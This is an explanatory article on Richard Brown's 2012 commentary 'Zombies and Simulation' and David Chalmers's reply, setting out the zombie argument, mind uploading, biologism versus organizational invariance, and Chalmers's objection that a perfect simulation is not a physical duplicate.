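# Richard Brown's "Zombies and Simulation" and Chalmers's reply

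## Background: zombies, uploads and the 2012 symposium

"Zombies and Simulation" is an article by the philosopher Richard Brown, published in 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 19, issue 7–8, pages 21–25) as a commentary on a much longer paper by fellow philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers thinks that zombies, creatures physically identical to conscious people but without conscious experience, are conceivable. He also thinks that a good enough computer simulation of a human brain would be conscious. Brown argues that if consciousness depends on biology, so that the simulated brain would *not* be conscious, then the conceivability of zombies has no bearing on the dispute between physicalism and dualism.

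Physicalism, which Chalmers often calls materialism, is the view that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical. Dualism is the view that consciousness is something further, which the physical facts alone do not fix. Dualists use zombies to argue for their view. They say that if there could be a creature physically identical to you but not conscious, then your consciousness must be something beyond the physical. If Brown's claim holds up, anyone who ties consciousness to biology could not use this argument.

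### The symposium

"The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (Chalmers 2010) prompted the 2012 symposium. It examines the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which people build machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves, those machines build better ones, and the process continues until it produces systems far more intelligent than any human. Most of the paper concerns whether this will happen and how to handle it. Towards the end, Chalmers asks what place would remain for human beings, and he discusses the transfer of human minds to computers as part of that question.

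In his *Introduction* to the symposium, guest editor Awret (2012) traces the project to a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed that the topic would suit a special issue. The commentaries filled two issues. Brown's appeared in the second, alongside pieces by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Susan Schneider, and others.

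Brown had already used simulated worlds to ask what dualists mean when they call a property nonphysical, in his blog post *The Matrix and Nonphysical Properties* (October 2009). He wrote a follow-up, *The Singularity and Simulation*, after hearing Chalmers give the singularity talk at the Graduate Center in New York and discussing the earlier post with him.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 contributions. He counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the commentators; the rest came from fields such as physics, psychiatry and cultural studies. About twelve articles dealt mainly with whether there will be a singularity, or AI at all. Only three, by Brown, Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, focused mainly on consciousness. Chalmers remarked that his original paper had discussed consciousness only briefly, and that his earlier work on the subject,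 or perhaps the journal's name, had prompted these three. His reply to Brown is four paragraphs long.

In his article, Brown says what follows *if* one holds that consciousness is biological. A reader can accept that conditional while denying that consciousness is biological. Awret therefore overstates Brown's thesis in writing that Brown argues against the principle Chalmers relies on when he says a simulated brain would be conscious.

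### The zombie argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes philosophical zombies as creatures that behave just as we do. Some even spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. In the version relevant here, a zombie's brain matches a conscious person's brain molecule for molecule. The only difference is that there is nothing it is like to be the zombie. It winces, praises food and stops at red lights, but it has no experience of pain, taste or sight.

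The physical match is essential. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many physicalists accept that a robot might lack experience even if it acted like a person and its internal parts did the same jobs as the parts of a brain. They would say that the robot lacks the physical properties on which experience depends. They can't say this about a zombie, because it has all of those properties.

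Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument with two letters. P stands for all the physical truths about the universe, down to the last particle. Q stands for some truth about experience, for example that someone is conscious. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, then P without Q is possible.
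3. If P without Q is possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Step 3 is the least controversial. Chalmers explains it with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God creates the universe and settles all the physical facts. If physicalism is true, God's work is then finished, because consciousness comes with the physics. But if a universe with the same physics and no consciousness is possible, God had more to do, and whatever that extra work added is not physical.

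In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers requires Q to be a positive truth, meaning a truth about the presence of some experience. Physicalists can allow that another universe has all our physics plus some extra nonphysical experiences, but not that one has all our physics and lacks experiences that ours contains.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on the word "conceivable", which has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. A situation is conceivable in this sense when ideal reasoning could find no contradiction in it, whether or not anyone can picture it. Chalmers gives some easy examples. Nobody can conceive of 2 + 2 being 5, but a flying pig is almost certainly conceivable, however unlikely. The denial of a mathematical theorem can seem conceivable at first glance if the proof is too hard for most of us, because most people who consider the denial will see nothing wrong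 with it. But a perfect reasoner would find the contradiction, so the denial is not conceivable in the strict sense.

Step 2 requires the strict sense of "conceivable" because it would fail on a looser one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on one loose standard, we could "conceive" of the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter being a fraction of two whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that it isn't, so conceivability of that kind is no guide to possibility. But the strict sense makes step 1 harder to establish. It isn't enough that zombies seem to make sense, since the idea might contain a hidden contradiction, as the idea of such a ratio does.

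Chalmers has offered several arguments that the idea of a zombie contains no hidden contradiction. In one of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a population of tiny people takes over the work of your brain, each using a phone to send and receive the signals that one neuron used to handle. Chalmers needs only that someone could coherently deny that this arrangement would be conscious. If that denial is coherent, he sees no reason why it should stop being coherent when neurons replace the tiny people. Dennett is not persuaded by such arguments. He thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough, and that consciousness just is a large collection of capacities for handling information, which zombies would share with us.

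Other physicalists accept step 1 but resist step 2. They say that zombies are conceivable but impossible, much as water could not have been anything other than H₂O, even though we could not have discovered this by reasoning alone. Chalmers's detailed response depends on distinguishing two ways a description can apply to a possible world (its primary and secondary intensions). According to Chalmers, most physicalists, at least among philosophers, belong to this second group.

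### Two kinds of possibility

"Possible", like "conceivable", needs careful definition. Some things are impossible only because of the laws of nature in our universe. If current physics is right, those laws rule out a signal that travels faster than light, but a universe with different laws might have allowed one. Philosophers say that such a signal is *metaphysically* possible, meaning that there could have been a world that contained it, but not *naturally* possible. A married bachelor is impossible in both senses, because no change to the laws of nature would make one possible.

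The zombie argument concerns only metaphysical possibility. A dualist can say that our universe has laws connecting brains with experiences, just as it has laws connecting mass with gravity, and that these laws guarantee consciousness to any physical copy of a conscious person. On that view nobody will ever meet a zombie, but there could still have been a universe with the same physics and without the connecting laws, and its inhabitants would be zombies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, physicalists therefore cannot answer the argument by saying that the laws of nature rule zombies out, since dualists can agree with that. Physicalists have to say that zombies are impossible whatever the laws are.

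Chalmers thinks that zombies are conceivable but does not expect any to exist under our laws of nature.

### Uploading and what it is worth

An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, meant to carry on that person's mental life. Chalmers arrives at the idea by asking how humans might live alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He sees four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration and expects that humans would eventually have to give up biological brains altogether to keep up with such machines.

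Chalmers describes several ways uploading might work. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it thinly, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to individual neurons, learn their behavior, and replace them one by one. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact, but it would require much finer brain scans than existed when he wrote.

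Chalmers says that a person deciding whether to be uploaded faces the questions of whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. These are separate questions because a conscious upload might still be somebody else, as an identical twin would be. Brown's article concerns consciousness, so we can set aside the puzzles about personal identity.

The question about consciousness matters most, since so much of what people value in life consists of experiences or depends on having them. Suppose that someone undergoes destructive uploading and the resulting upload has no experience. It may finish that person's book and remember the children's birthdays, but it enjoys none of it. Chalmers says that the person would then arguably not exist at all, or would have at best "a sort of zombified existence". (He is using the word loosely. He and Brown disagree about whether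 a simulated being could be a zombie in the strict sense, a *physical* duplicate without consciousness.) Friends and family would have no direct way of checking whether the upload was conscious. A faithful upload would say that it was, because the original person would have said so, and Chalmers observes that we have no "consciousness meter" to test this.

### Organization or biology

Two rival views give opposite answers to the question of whether uploads would be conscious.

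Chalmers's answer is organizational invariance. This is the thesis that, given our laws of nature, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious brain has the same experience. "Functional organization" means the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts: which part affects which, and how each responds to what it receives. "Fine-grained" means that a rough match in outward behavior won't do. Chalmers has in mind an upload in which, for every neuron in the original brain, some element in the computer turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and likewise for smaller components wherever those matter. Such an upload is a functional duplicate of the brain, a copy with the same pattern of causes and effects in a different material. (He assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do. If some of the brain's workings turn out to be impossible to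 compute, an upload of this kind cannot exist.)

Many properties do not carry over to a simulation. A simulated rainstorm, for example, is not wet. Other properties do carry over, and Brown repeats Chalmers's example that a simulated computer is a computer. If one machine perfectly simulates another, the simulated machine really does compute, because being a computer requires only the right organization, in any material that can support it. The thesis of organizational invariance holds that consciousness carries over in the same way. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with a thought experiment about replacing a brain's parts one at a time.

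Biologism is the view that consciousness requires biological material or processes. On this view, a simulated brain could model what a conscious brain does, but it would not be conscious even if it reproduced the original's organization exactly, just as a simulated storm is not wet. Chalmers names Ned Block and John Searle as philosophers sympathetic to biological theories, and Dennett and himself as sympathetic to functional theories.

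Whether consciousness depends on organization or biology is a separate question from whether physicalism or dualism is true. Dennett is a physicalist and Chalmers a dualist, yet both think that consciousness depends on the right organization. Block, whom Chalmers also lists as a physicalist, leans towards biology. The combination of biologism with physicalism is called biological materialism, and it matters most for Brown's argument. A biological materialist thinks that experience is a physical feature of living brains, but may well be inclined to think that zombies are conceivable. Brown proposes that such a person can accept that zombies are conceivable and remain a physicalist.

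## Brown's argument from simulated worlds

In the abstract of "Zombies and Simulation", Brown claims that dualism could be true of a zombie world, that simulation forces a change to the conclusion of the standard zombie argument, and that, for anyone who accepts biologism, the conceivability of zombies is irrelevant to the dispute between physicalism and dualism. This account relies on the abstract and on Chalmers's reply, which reports the steps behind these claims, rather than on the article itself. It also draws on Brown's other writings on the same ideas.

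The claim about irrelevance applies only to people who tie consciousness to biology. Chalmers does not, so Brown is not accusing him of contradicting himself. Brown had met people with this view at a seminar on Chalmers's singularity paper. In his post *The Singularity, Again*, he describes both Prinz and Block as thinking that something about biology matters for consciousness. Block is a physicalist, and the zombie argument is meant to persuade physicalists.

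Brown doesn't commit to biologism either. At the seminar he suggested that people might upload themselves for a free trial and then return to their biological brains. He thought that if they remembered being conscious as uploads, that would be strong evidence that they had been.

### Dualism in a zombie world

The claim that dualism could be true of a zombie world builds on a short note by Chalmers (1990), *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*. Cartesian dualism is Descartes's view that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other. Chalmers described creatures who would have good reason to believe this view, to show that it is less outlandish than people suppose.

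The creatures live in a kind of computer simulation common in research on artificial life. One part of the program runs their environment, and a separate part runs their thoughts and decisions. Chalmers supposes that the creatures evolve until they are rational and begin to do science.

The inhabitants of the simulated world study their surroundings, find regularities and work out laws of physics. Then they wonder whether the same laws govern their own behavior. They don't, because the inhabitants' thinking follows different rules and takes place on a computer in another universe, which they can't observe. When they try to trace the causes of what they do, they reach a point where they can find no further cause. If they look inside their heads, they find an empty box. They would have to conclude that they have some kind of nonmaterial mind.

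According to Chalmers, Brown adds that the same could be true of zombies. If the creatures had no experience at all but both parts of the program kept running, their heads would still be empty and they would still reason. If they took up philosophy, they would still argue for nonmaterial minds, and they would still be right in the sense of the 1990 note.

Chalmers agrees. He suggests calling this *process dualism*, because the creatures' thinking and their environment run on distinct sorts of process. If the thinking essentially involves consciousness, the result is close to Descartes's view. If it doesn't, mind and body still interact and run on separate processes, but the creatures have no conscious experience.

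The creatures with empty heads are zombies only in a loose sense, because they are not physical duplicates of us. Brown's 2009 post, *The Matrix and Nonphysical Properties*, contains a case that fits the strict definition. The post responds to Chalmers's paper *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, which considers people whose minds exchange all their inputs and outputs with a simulated world, as a brain in a vat might. Brown imagines a twin who is physically identical to him but has no consciousness, and who has been connected to such a simulation since birth. The physics that people could discover inside the simulation describes a world of bits. Even if that physics were complete, nobody could use it to deduce anything about the twin's brain, which is outside the simulation. The twin's mental properties are therefore nonphysical by the standards of the simulation's physics, even though the twin is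 a zombie.

One reader of the post objected that the ones and zeros must be stored in ordinary hardware, so everything is physical. Brown replied that people inside the simulation could know every fact of their own physics and still be unable to deduce the hardware, which makes it nonphysical *for them*. He also granted that we could widen "physics" to cover the outside world, and that physicalism might then be true even in a matrix.

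Brown compared a brain living an ordinary life in a world where physicalism is true with an exact copy that has spent its life connected to a simulation. On this account, physicalism is true in the first case and dualism in the second, though the two brains are physically identical. Brown concluded that physicalism would then be nothing more than the hypothesis that we are not in a matrix.

Chalmers objected in conversation that Brown had described only one kind of dualism, and not the kind the zombie argument concerns. In *The Singularity and Simulation*, Brown called this a fair point and admitted that he had presented the argument sloppily. But he also challenged dualists to say what they mean by "nonphysical", since the word has a clear meaning in the matrix case and he knew of no other account of it. He wouldn't let them point to pain or the experience of green as examples, because the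 two sides dispute whether those are nonphysical.

The challenge is reasonable, but process dualism does not undermine the zombie argument. The argument requires a world that matches ours physically and lacks consciousness. That world can also contain unconscious machinery that its physics leaves out. Chalmers can therefore agree with Brown about process dualism and still keep the zombie argument. To threaten that argument, Brown needs a zombie whose possibility a physicalist could accept without giving up physicalism.

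### A zombie made by simulation

Brown's candidate is a person inside a different sort of simulation, one that simulates the physics of a whole world and has no separate program for thinking. The people in it have brains made of simulated particles, so anyone who looked inside a head would find a brain.

Chalmers presents the argument as an attempt to reconcile biological materialism with the conceivability and possibility of zombies. His summary is only a few sentences long. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows (the numbering and the exact wording are a reconstruction):

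1. Suppose that biological materialism is true, so that consciousness is physical and requires biology.
2. Suppose that a computer perfectly simulates a conscious person, in a world that perfectly simulates our physics.
3. By biologism, the simulated person is not conscious.
4. The simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original.
5. So a physical duplicate without consciousness, which is to say a zombie, is possible even though physicalism is true.

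Suppose Nadia burns her hand on a kettle. Signals travel up her arm, neurons fire in her brain, she swears, and she puts her hand under the cold tap. She also feels pain. If biological materialism is true, the pain is itself a physical process in her living brain, so a complete physical description of Nadia leaves nothing out.

Now a computer simulates Nadia, her kettle and the rest of her world, down to the last particle. The simulated Nadia touches the simulated kettle, swears at the same moment and reaches for the tap. A simulated doctor who examined her would find neurons, and a simulated physicist would find the same laws that our physicists have found. If asked, she would say that her hand hurt. But the simulation runs on computer chips, with no living tissue, so according to biologism she feels nothing.

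If we count the simulated Nadia as a physical duplicate of Nadia, then the simulation is a zombie. Yet the difference between them is physical, and Nadia has no nonphysical extra. She is alive, with real cells, and her counterpart is a pattern of activity in a machine. A biological materialist can say that this difference explains why only Nadia is in pain.

Physicalists normally resist the zombie argument by denying that zombies are conceivable or that whatever is conceivable is possible. Brown's biological materialist can grant both claims and still deny that the possibility of zombies makes physicalism false, which is supposed to be the argument's least controversial step. In Kripke's image, God has no more to do for Nadia once her living brain is in place. Her counterpart lacks pain because she is made of something else, not because God left out a nonphysical ingredient.

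Brown had sketched something similar in *The Matrix and Nonphysical Properties*. He wrote that if we are living in a matrix, then conceiving of zombies is just conceiving of a simulation full of non-player characters, the figures in a video game that no player controls. He didn't think this showed that physicalism is false. The 2012 argument replaces the assumption that we live in a matrix with biologism.

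### Why count the simulated person as a duplicate?

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Chalmers rejects because, he argues, a perfect simulation of a physical system is not a physical duplicate of it. The abstract and Chalmers's summary contain little about why Brown accepts this step. Brown's other writings suggest a reason, though it is a reconstruction.

Part of Brown's argument comes from Chalmers himself. In a comment under the 2009 post, Brown explains Chalmers's view that people who discovered that they lived in a simulation would learn what their world is ultimately made of. They wouldn't learn that their tables and trees were illusions, because their word "table" had always referred to simulated tables. If that is right, one might say the same about brains. The simulated Nadia has a real brain by the standards of her world, and her world has a real physics, which happens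 to be the same as ours.

The other part is how Brown understands the zombie argument. In *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, a chapter introducing Chalmers's work, he writes that the argument involves thinking of the zombie world as if it were the actual world and then asking what would be true. Suppose we treat the simulated Nadia's world that way. "Neuron" and "electron" now refer to what her scientists call by those names, and every sentence in our physics textbooks is true. If biologism is true, nobody there is conscious. So if a zombie world only has to satisfy our physical description when we consider it as actual, hers seems to qualify.

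This gives step 4 some support, but it doesn't settle whether matching the description is enough. A dualist can object that the zombie in the original argument had flesh and blood, which the simulated Nadia lacks.

### What changes with organizational invariance

Suppose we replace biologism with organizational invariance in the same example. The simulated Nadia has the same fine-grained organization as Nadia, and the computer that runs her is in our universe and obeys our laws, so her hand hurts too. Step 3 is then false, and she is not a zombie, whether or not we call her a physical duplicate.

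This doesn't make zombies inconceivable, because Chalmers's zombies belong to a universe without our laws connecting brains with experience. On his view, a good enough simulation would be conscious, so those zombies can't be explained away as unconscious simulations. The zombie argument is therefore no weaker than before on his view.

Biologism is compatible with both physicalism and dualism. A dualist could believe that the laws of nature attach experience only to living tissue. This dualist and the biological materialist would agree that Nadia is in pain and that her simulated counterpart isn't. If the counterpart counts as a zombie, both should find zombies conceivable, whichever is right about the nature of pain. That is probably why Brown calls the conceivability of zombies "irrelevant" and not merely inconclusive. We should expect it on either view, so it can't help us choose between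 them.

It also shows why Brown thinks the standard conclusion has to change. The zombie argument's conclusion is that physicalism is false, with no conditions attached. If a simulated person can be a zombie in a world where consciousness is a physical feature of living things, that conclusion doesn't follow from the possibility of zombies alone. Brown doesn't give a replacement conclusion in his abstract, and Chalmers doesn't report one.

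### Shombies

Brown is inclined to say that zombies are *not* conceivable, so he offers the biological materialist's way out for others to use. His own challenge to dualists uses the *shombie*, a purely physical duplicate of you that is conscious just as you are. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, he points out that dualists must say consciousness always requires something beyond our physics. If shombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then consciousness could exist with nothing beyond our physics, and dualism is false. Brown says that, given this link between conceivability and possibility, zombies and shombies can't both be conceivable in the strict sense, though each seems conceivable to some philosophers.

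Brown thinks we can learn more from this disagreement about the philosophers than about consciousness. In an interview with 3:AM, he said that people's intuitions about such cases probably come from theories they have already absorbed. Someone who feels sure that zombies are possible shows that they are either a dualist or a physicalist who sees no link between conceivability and possibility. In his post *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown adds that we don't yet know enough about the brain to tell which of the two creatures is really conceivable. In *The Problem of Zombie Minds*, he wants to "deprioritize" such arguments, a term he borrows from the police. He considers them legitimate but thinks they should wait while researchers develop specific theories of consciousness and test them against evidence from the brain.

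## Chalmers's reply: a simulation is not a physical duplicate

Chalmers rejects one step of Brown's argument, the claim that a perfectly simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original. He points out that a brain simulated on a computer is made of silicon, not neurons. The simulated Nadia therefore shares Nadia's pattern of causes and effects but not her physical make-up, so she is only a functional duplicate.

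If that is right, the example doesn't reconcile zombies with physicalism. Biological materialists already think that something could work just like a brain but feel nothing because it was made of the wrong material. Brown would need a creature that had Nadia's cells and molecules but felt no pain, and the simulation isn't one.

Brown could answer that the simulated Nadia has a real brain by the standards of her own world. Chalmers agrees that, to the people there, she would seem to have the same physical structure that Nadia seems to us to have. He denies that this makes her a duplicate, comparing her with the watery stuff on Twin Earth to explain why.

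### Water and Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that looks just like ours. Its lakes and oceans hold a clear liquid that people drink, swim in and call "water", but the liquid is made of a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The usual conclusion is that Twin Earth has no water, only something that looks like it.

Suppose chemists announce tomorrow that the liquid in *our* oceans has been XYZ all along. We would conclude that water is XYZ, not that nobody has ever drunk water.

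The two verdicts differ because we are asking different questions about XYZ. In the notes to *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers distinguishes these questions by the kind of "if" they involve. If our oceans *are* full of XYZ, then water is XYZ, but if they *had been* full of XYZ, water would still have been H₂O. In the first case we treat the XYZ world as a hypothesis about our own world, while in the second we keep our own world as it is and consider an alternative.

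The *primary intension* of "water" is what the word picks out in a world when we treat that world as our own. Roughly, that is whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes there. The *secondary intension* is what the word picks out in a world given what water is in our world, so it is H₂O in every world. XYZ satisfies the primary intension of "water" but not the secondary one.

### Two readings of the physical description

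P, the complete physical description in the zombie argument, contains words like "mass" and "charge". In his paper on the two-dimensional argument, Chalmers suggests that these words work like "water". We identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. The primary intension of "mass" picks out whatever property plays that role in a given world, and the secondary intension picks out the property that plays it in ours.

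In another world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might play the role that mass plays in ours. If a world had schmass in place of mass and "schmarge" in place of charge, in the same arrangement and obeying the same equations, it would have the same structure as ours, but different properties would fill that structure. It would satisfy the primary intension of P but not its secondary intension.

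The simulated Nadia's world is similar, because states of the computer play the roles of mass and charge for the people inside it. So if we take their point of view, she may satisfy the primary intension of P. But she doesn't satisfy the secondary intension, which requires real mass and charge arranged as they are in Nadia's body. The computer's real mass and charge are arranged differently.

Chalmers holds that a being must satisfy the secondary intension of P to be a zombie in the sense that matters for physicalism. Physicalism is a claim about what our world is made of, and it implies that *this* mass and charge, in this arrangement, could not have existed without consciousness. A world of schmass can't be a counterexample to this, just as we can't learn how H₂O behaves by experimenting on XYZ.

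### The full zombie argument

With these two readings, Chalmers restates the zombie argument. As before, Q is a truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious.

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, then it is primarily possible (the primary intension of "P without Q" is true of some possible world).
3. If P without Q is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible (the secondary intension is true of some possible world) or Russellian monism is true.
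4. If P without Q is secondarily possible, then physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

In Step 2, Chalmers answers physicalists who say that zombies, like water without H₂O, are conceivable but impossible. He replies that when we conceive of water that isn't H₂O, we are conceiving of something like Twin Earth, which is possible. Our only mistake would be to call the liquid there water. In cases like this, a conceivable description is still true of some possible world, as long as we read it by its primary intension.

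Step 3 deals with the gap between the two readings, which Chalmers thinks does not exist for consciousness. Anything that feels like consciousness *is* consciousness, whereas something can look like water without being water. If zombies are primarily but not secondarily possible, the difference must therefore come from P. The structure that physics describes would not guarantee consciousness by itself, but it would together with whatever fills it in our world.

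This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, who held that we learn from science how physical things are related but not what they are like in themselves. Russellian monists hold that the intrinsic nature of physical things accounts for consciousness. The properties that play the roles of mass and charge might themselves be experiences, or they might together make up experience when arranged in the right way. Chalmers says the view is a form of physicalism if we count those intrinsic properties as physical. He adds that many physicalists will want to reject it because it has so much in common with dualism.

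Brown's example belongs at step 3. According to Chalmers, it shows at best that zombies are primarily possible, and only because a functional duplicate accurate to the smallest detail could lack consciousness. The full argument allows for that.

Brown was therefore right that the simple conclusion, "physicalism is false", is too strong. But Chalmers had already published the version with the exception in 2009, three years before their exchange, for reasons unrelated to simulation.

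### How close is biologism to Russellian monism?

Chalmers says that the biological view "might be seen as a variant" of Russellian monism. If Nadia and her simulated counterpart match in every function but only Nadia feels pain, then what carries out the functions must make a difference to experience, as Russellian monists also think.

The comparison may seem unfair, because people who tie consciousness to biology usually talk about cells and chemistry, not the intrinsic nature of charge. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* defines a "biological requirement" as the claim that a being must have biological states to be conscious, at least given the laws of nature. That definition doesn't mention intrinsic natures.

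Neither Chalmers nor Brown pursues this worry, but an example helps settle it. If a robot has a chip in place of each neuron, a biological materialist can explain its lack of feeling by saying that no ions cross any membranes in its head, and physics can describe that difference completely. The simulated Nadia is a harder case, because whenever an ion crosses a membrane in Nadia's brain, a simulated ion crosses a simulated membrane in her counterpart's. If the right chemistry is only a matter of structure, the counterpart has it, and biologism gives no reason to deny that she is in pain. To deny it, the biological materialist has to say that pain requires real ions, not just things that play their role.

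So the comparison is fair for perfect simulations, but not for biologism in general. Even for perfect simulations, the likeness is limited, because a biological materialist needn't believe that ions contain any ingredient of experience.

Chalmers mentions another difference. Other Russellian monists hold that someone who fully understood the intrinsic nature of matter could work out by reasoning alone that experience comes with it. The biological view doesn't have to include this claim.

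But leaving intrinsic natures out of P creates a problem that Chalmers's reply doesn't discuss. Suppose we add a full account of them to P, in terms that leave no gap between a role and what fills it. The simulated Nadia then no longer fits the description on either reading. If experience still doesn't follow from the longer description by reasoning alone, a zombie that fits that description is conceivable, and the zombie argument can be made again. So even with Brown's example, the biological materialist must either deny that whatever is conceivable is possible, as many physicalists did before Brown, or accept that experience does follow and so become a more ordinary Russellian monist.

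In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) show how a theory of intrinsic natures could lead to doubts about simulated minds without starting from biology. They consider panpsychism, the view that experience, or something that makes it up, is a basic feature of the physical world like mass or charge. They suggest that brains may produce experience by manipulating these basic features directly, in continuously varying amounts, whereas a digital computer would only represent the amounts as numbers. They compare this to a mercury thermometer, in which the mercury expands, while a digital simulation of it only calculates the expansion. If experience works like this, simulated people might have no experience, or only incoherent experience, and the only way to build something with our experiences might be to build a brain.

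Summers and Arvan don't claim that panpsychism is true, and they allow that digital minds might be conscious even if it is. Panpsychism alone wouldn't rule that out, since computer chips are made of the same basic ingredients as brains. Doubt about digital consciousness also depends on the idea that digital computers can't combine those ingredients in the right way.

Brown does not appear to have published an answer to Chalmers's objection. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, he accepts Chalmers's framework for the sake of argument but doesn't discuss whether a simulation is a physical duplicate. In his 3:AM interview with Marshall, *Shombies vs Zombies*, Brown said that Russellian monism could count as dualism, because it involves properties beyond our physics, or as physicalism, if physics one day expands to include those properties as it once expanded to include fields.

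Brown also suggested to Marshall that people who claim to conceive of zombies may only be conceiving of a world physically *very similar* to ours. Chalmers objects to the simulated zombie in much the same way, arguing that what Brown has described resembles a physical duplicate but isn't one.

### What if physics describes only structure?

Chalmers's own views about physics might seem to undermine his reply. In his book *Reality+*, whose critics he answers in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he argued that physical theories are theories of structure and that photons are whatever plays the photon role. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, he says that a computer simulating a world reproduces its causal structure down to its fundamental objects. If physics describes only structure, and the simulation has all of that structure, then the simulated Nadia would seem to be a physical duplicate.

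To judge from these works, he would answer that the role tells us how to identify photons but isn't what makes something a photon. Chalmers explicitly says the same about space, arguing that something that isn't space could have played the role that space plays in our world. Other philosophers think that in every possible world, mass is whatever plays the mass role. Chalmers finds this view less plausible but acknowledges that it would remove the gap between the two readings of "mass". If the same were true of every term in P, the simulated Nadia would have a much better claim to be a duplicate.

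That wouldn't rescue Brown's argument, though. Chalmers discusses the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's distinction between a narrow and a wide sense of "physical". The narrow sense covers only the properties that physical theory describes, while the wide sense also covers the underlying nature of physical objects. Chalmers doesn't apply this distinction to Brown's example in his reply, but doing so strengthens his case.

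In the narrow sense of "physical", the simulated Nadia counts as a duplicate because her structure matches Nadia's. But if the two have the same physical properties and only Nadia is in pain, then Nadia's pain depends on something that isn't physical in this sense, and biological materialism is false. In the wide sense, Nadia's pain can be physical, because it can depend on what her neurons are really made of. But the simulated Nadia is made of something else, so she isn't a duplicate. Brown needs the narrow sense to get a zombie and the wide sense to keep physicalism, but his argument has to use the same sense throughout.

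A biological materialist might keep to the narrow sense and point out that, seen from outside the simulation, a computer and a brain also differ in structure. For example, the computer's currents run through chips, a difference that physics can describe. But if this difference counts, the simulated Nadia isn't a duplicate even in the narrow sense.

### What if our own world is a simulation?

Chalmers holds in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that we would still have real tables and trees in a simulation. Why, then, does he deny that a simulated brain is made of neurons?

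Whether simulated hair is real hair depends on whether we are inside the simulation. If we are, our hair is real hair made of bits. If we are not, and someone else is running the simulation, the people in it have only virtual hair, according to *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. Brown's example is the second kind of case, because Nadia lives in our world and her counterpart exists inside a computer in it. Chalmers can consistently say both that the counterpart has no neurons and that we would have neurons even if our whole world turned out to be a simulation.

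Suppose it did turn out that way, and our minds arise inside the simulation along with everything else. Chalmers doesn't apply this case to Brown's argument, but the consequences are fairly clear. Nadia's neurons would be patterns in some larger computer, but they would still be neurons, and she would still feel the burn on her hand. A biological materialist would have to accept that at least one kind of simulated brain is conscious.

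A simulation could then also be a physical duplicate of Nadia. If the owners of the larger computer ran the same program again on the same machine, the second Nadia would be made of exactly what the first is made of. But if physicalism is true, the second Nadia would feel pain too, so Brown would have a physical duplicate but not a zombie.

The biological materialist could still insist that simulations built by *us* feel nothing, since they run on silicon. That would be harder to defend than before, because our silicon and our neurons would both be patterns in the larger computer, and it isn't obvious why only the neurons could support pain.

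One could also live in a simulation as a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying one's experiences. Summers and Arvan argue that if panpsychism is true, this may be the only way to live in one. Someone who thinks that no simulated brain could be conscious should agree that this is the only way we could be living in one, because we are conscious. But then our thinking would take place outside the world that our physics describes. The brains that our surgeons operate on would not produce our experience, so biological materialism would be false of the only brains we have ever examined.

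## Does the conceivability of zombies count against conscious uploads?

Chalmers thinks that a perfect physical copy of you could have had no experience if the laws of nature had been different. Yet he expects uploads to be conscious. This may seem odd, because an upload is a less faithful copy that shares your organization but not your cells.

In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers reports that this combination of views puzzled Dennett. Dennett liked Chalmers's arguments that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious, and he wondered why anyone who accepted them would still believe that zombies are conceivable. In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), Dennett called the singularity paper "a mystery story of sorts", and Chalmers took him to mean that its real subject was consciousness.

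### Two independent questions

Chalmers replies that whether consciousness depends on biology or organization is independent of whether physicalism or dualism is true. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he describes the first as a question about the shape of the laws that connect physical systems with experience, meaning which systems have experience. The second is about the strength of those laws, meaning whether they could have been different.

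The conceivability of zombies bears only on whether the laws linking physical systems to experience hold necessarily. Chalmers compares this to relativity, since we can make sense of a world without it and that doesn't count against Einstein's theory. Likewise, we can't tell from the conceivability of zombies whether our own laws link experience to neurons specifically or to anything organized as neurons are.

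If the conceivability of zombies were a reason to doubt that uploads are conscious, it would also be an equally good reason to doubt that other people are, since a zombie is a copy of a biological human being. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from the singularity paper, Chalmers admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but adds that we have no idea how a neural system could be either.

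Accepting that zombies are conceivable does, however, make it harder to show that an upload is conscious. For Dennett, once we know that an upload has the right capacities, there is no further question about whether it is conscious. On Chalmers's view, someone could know everything about how an upload works and still wonder whether it is conscious, so he needs separate evidence about the laws of our world.

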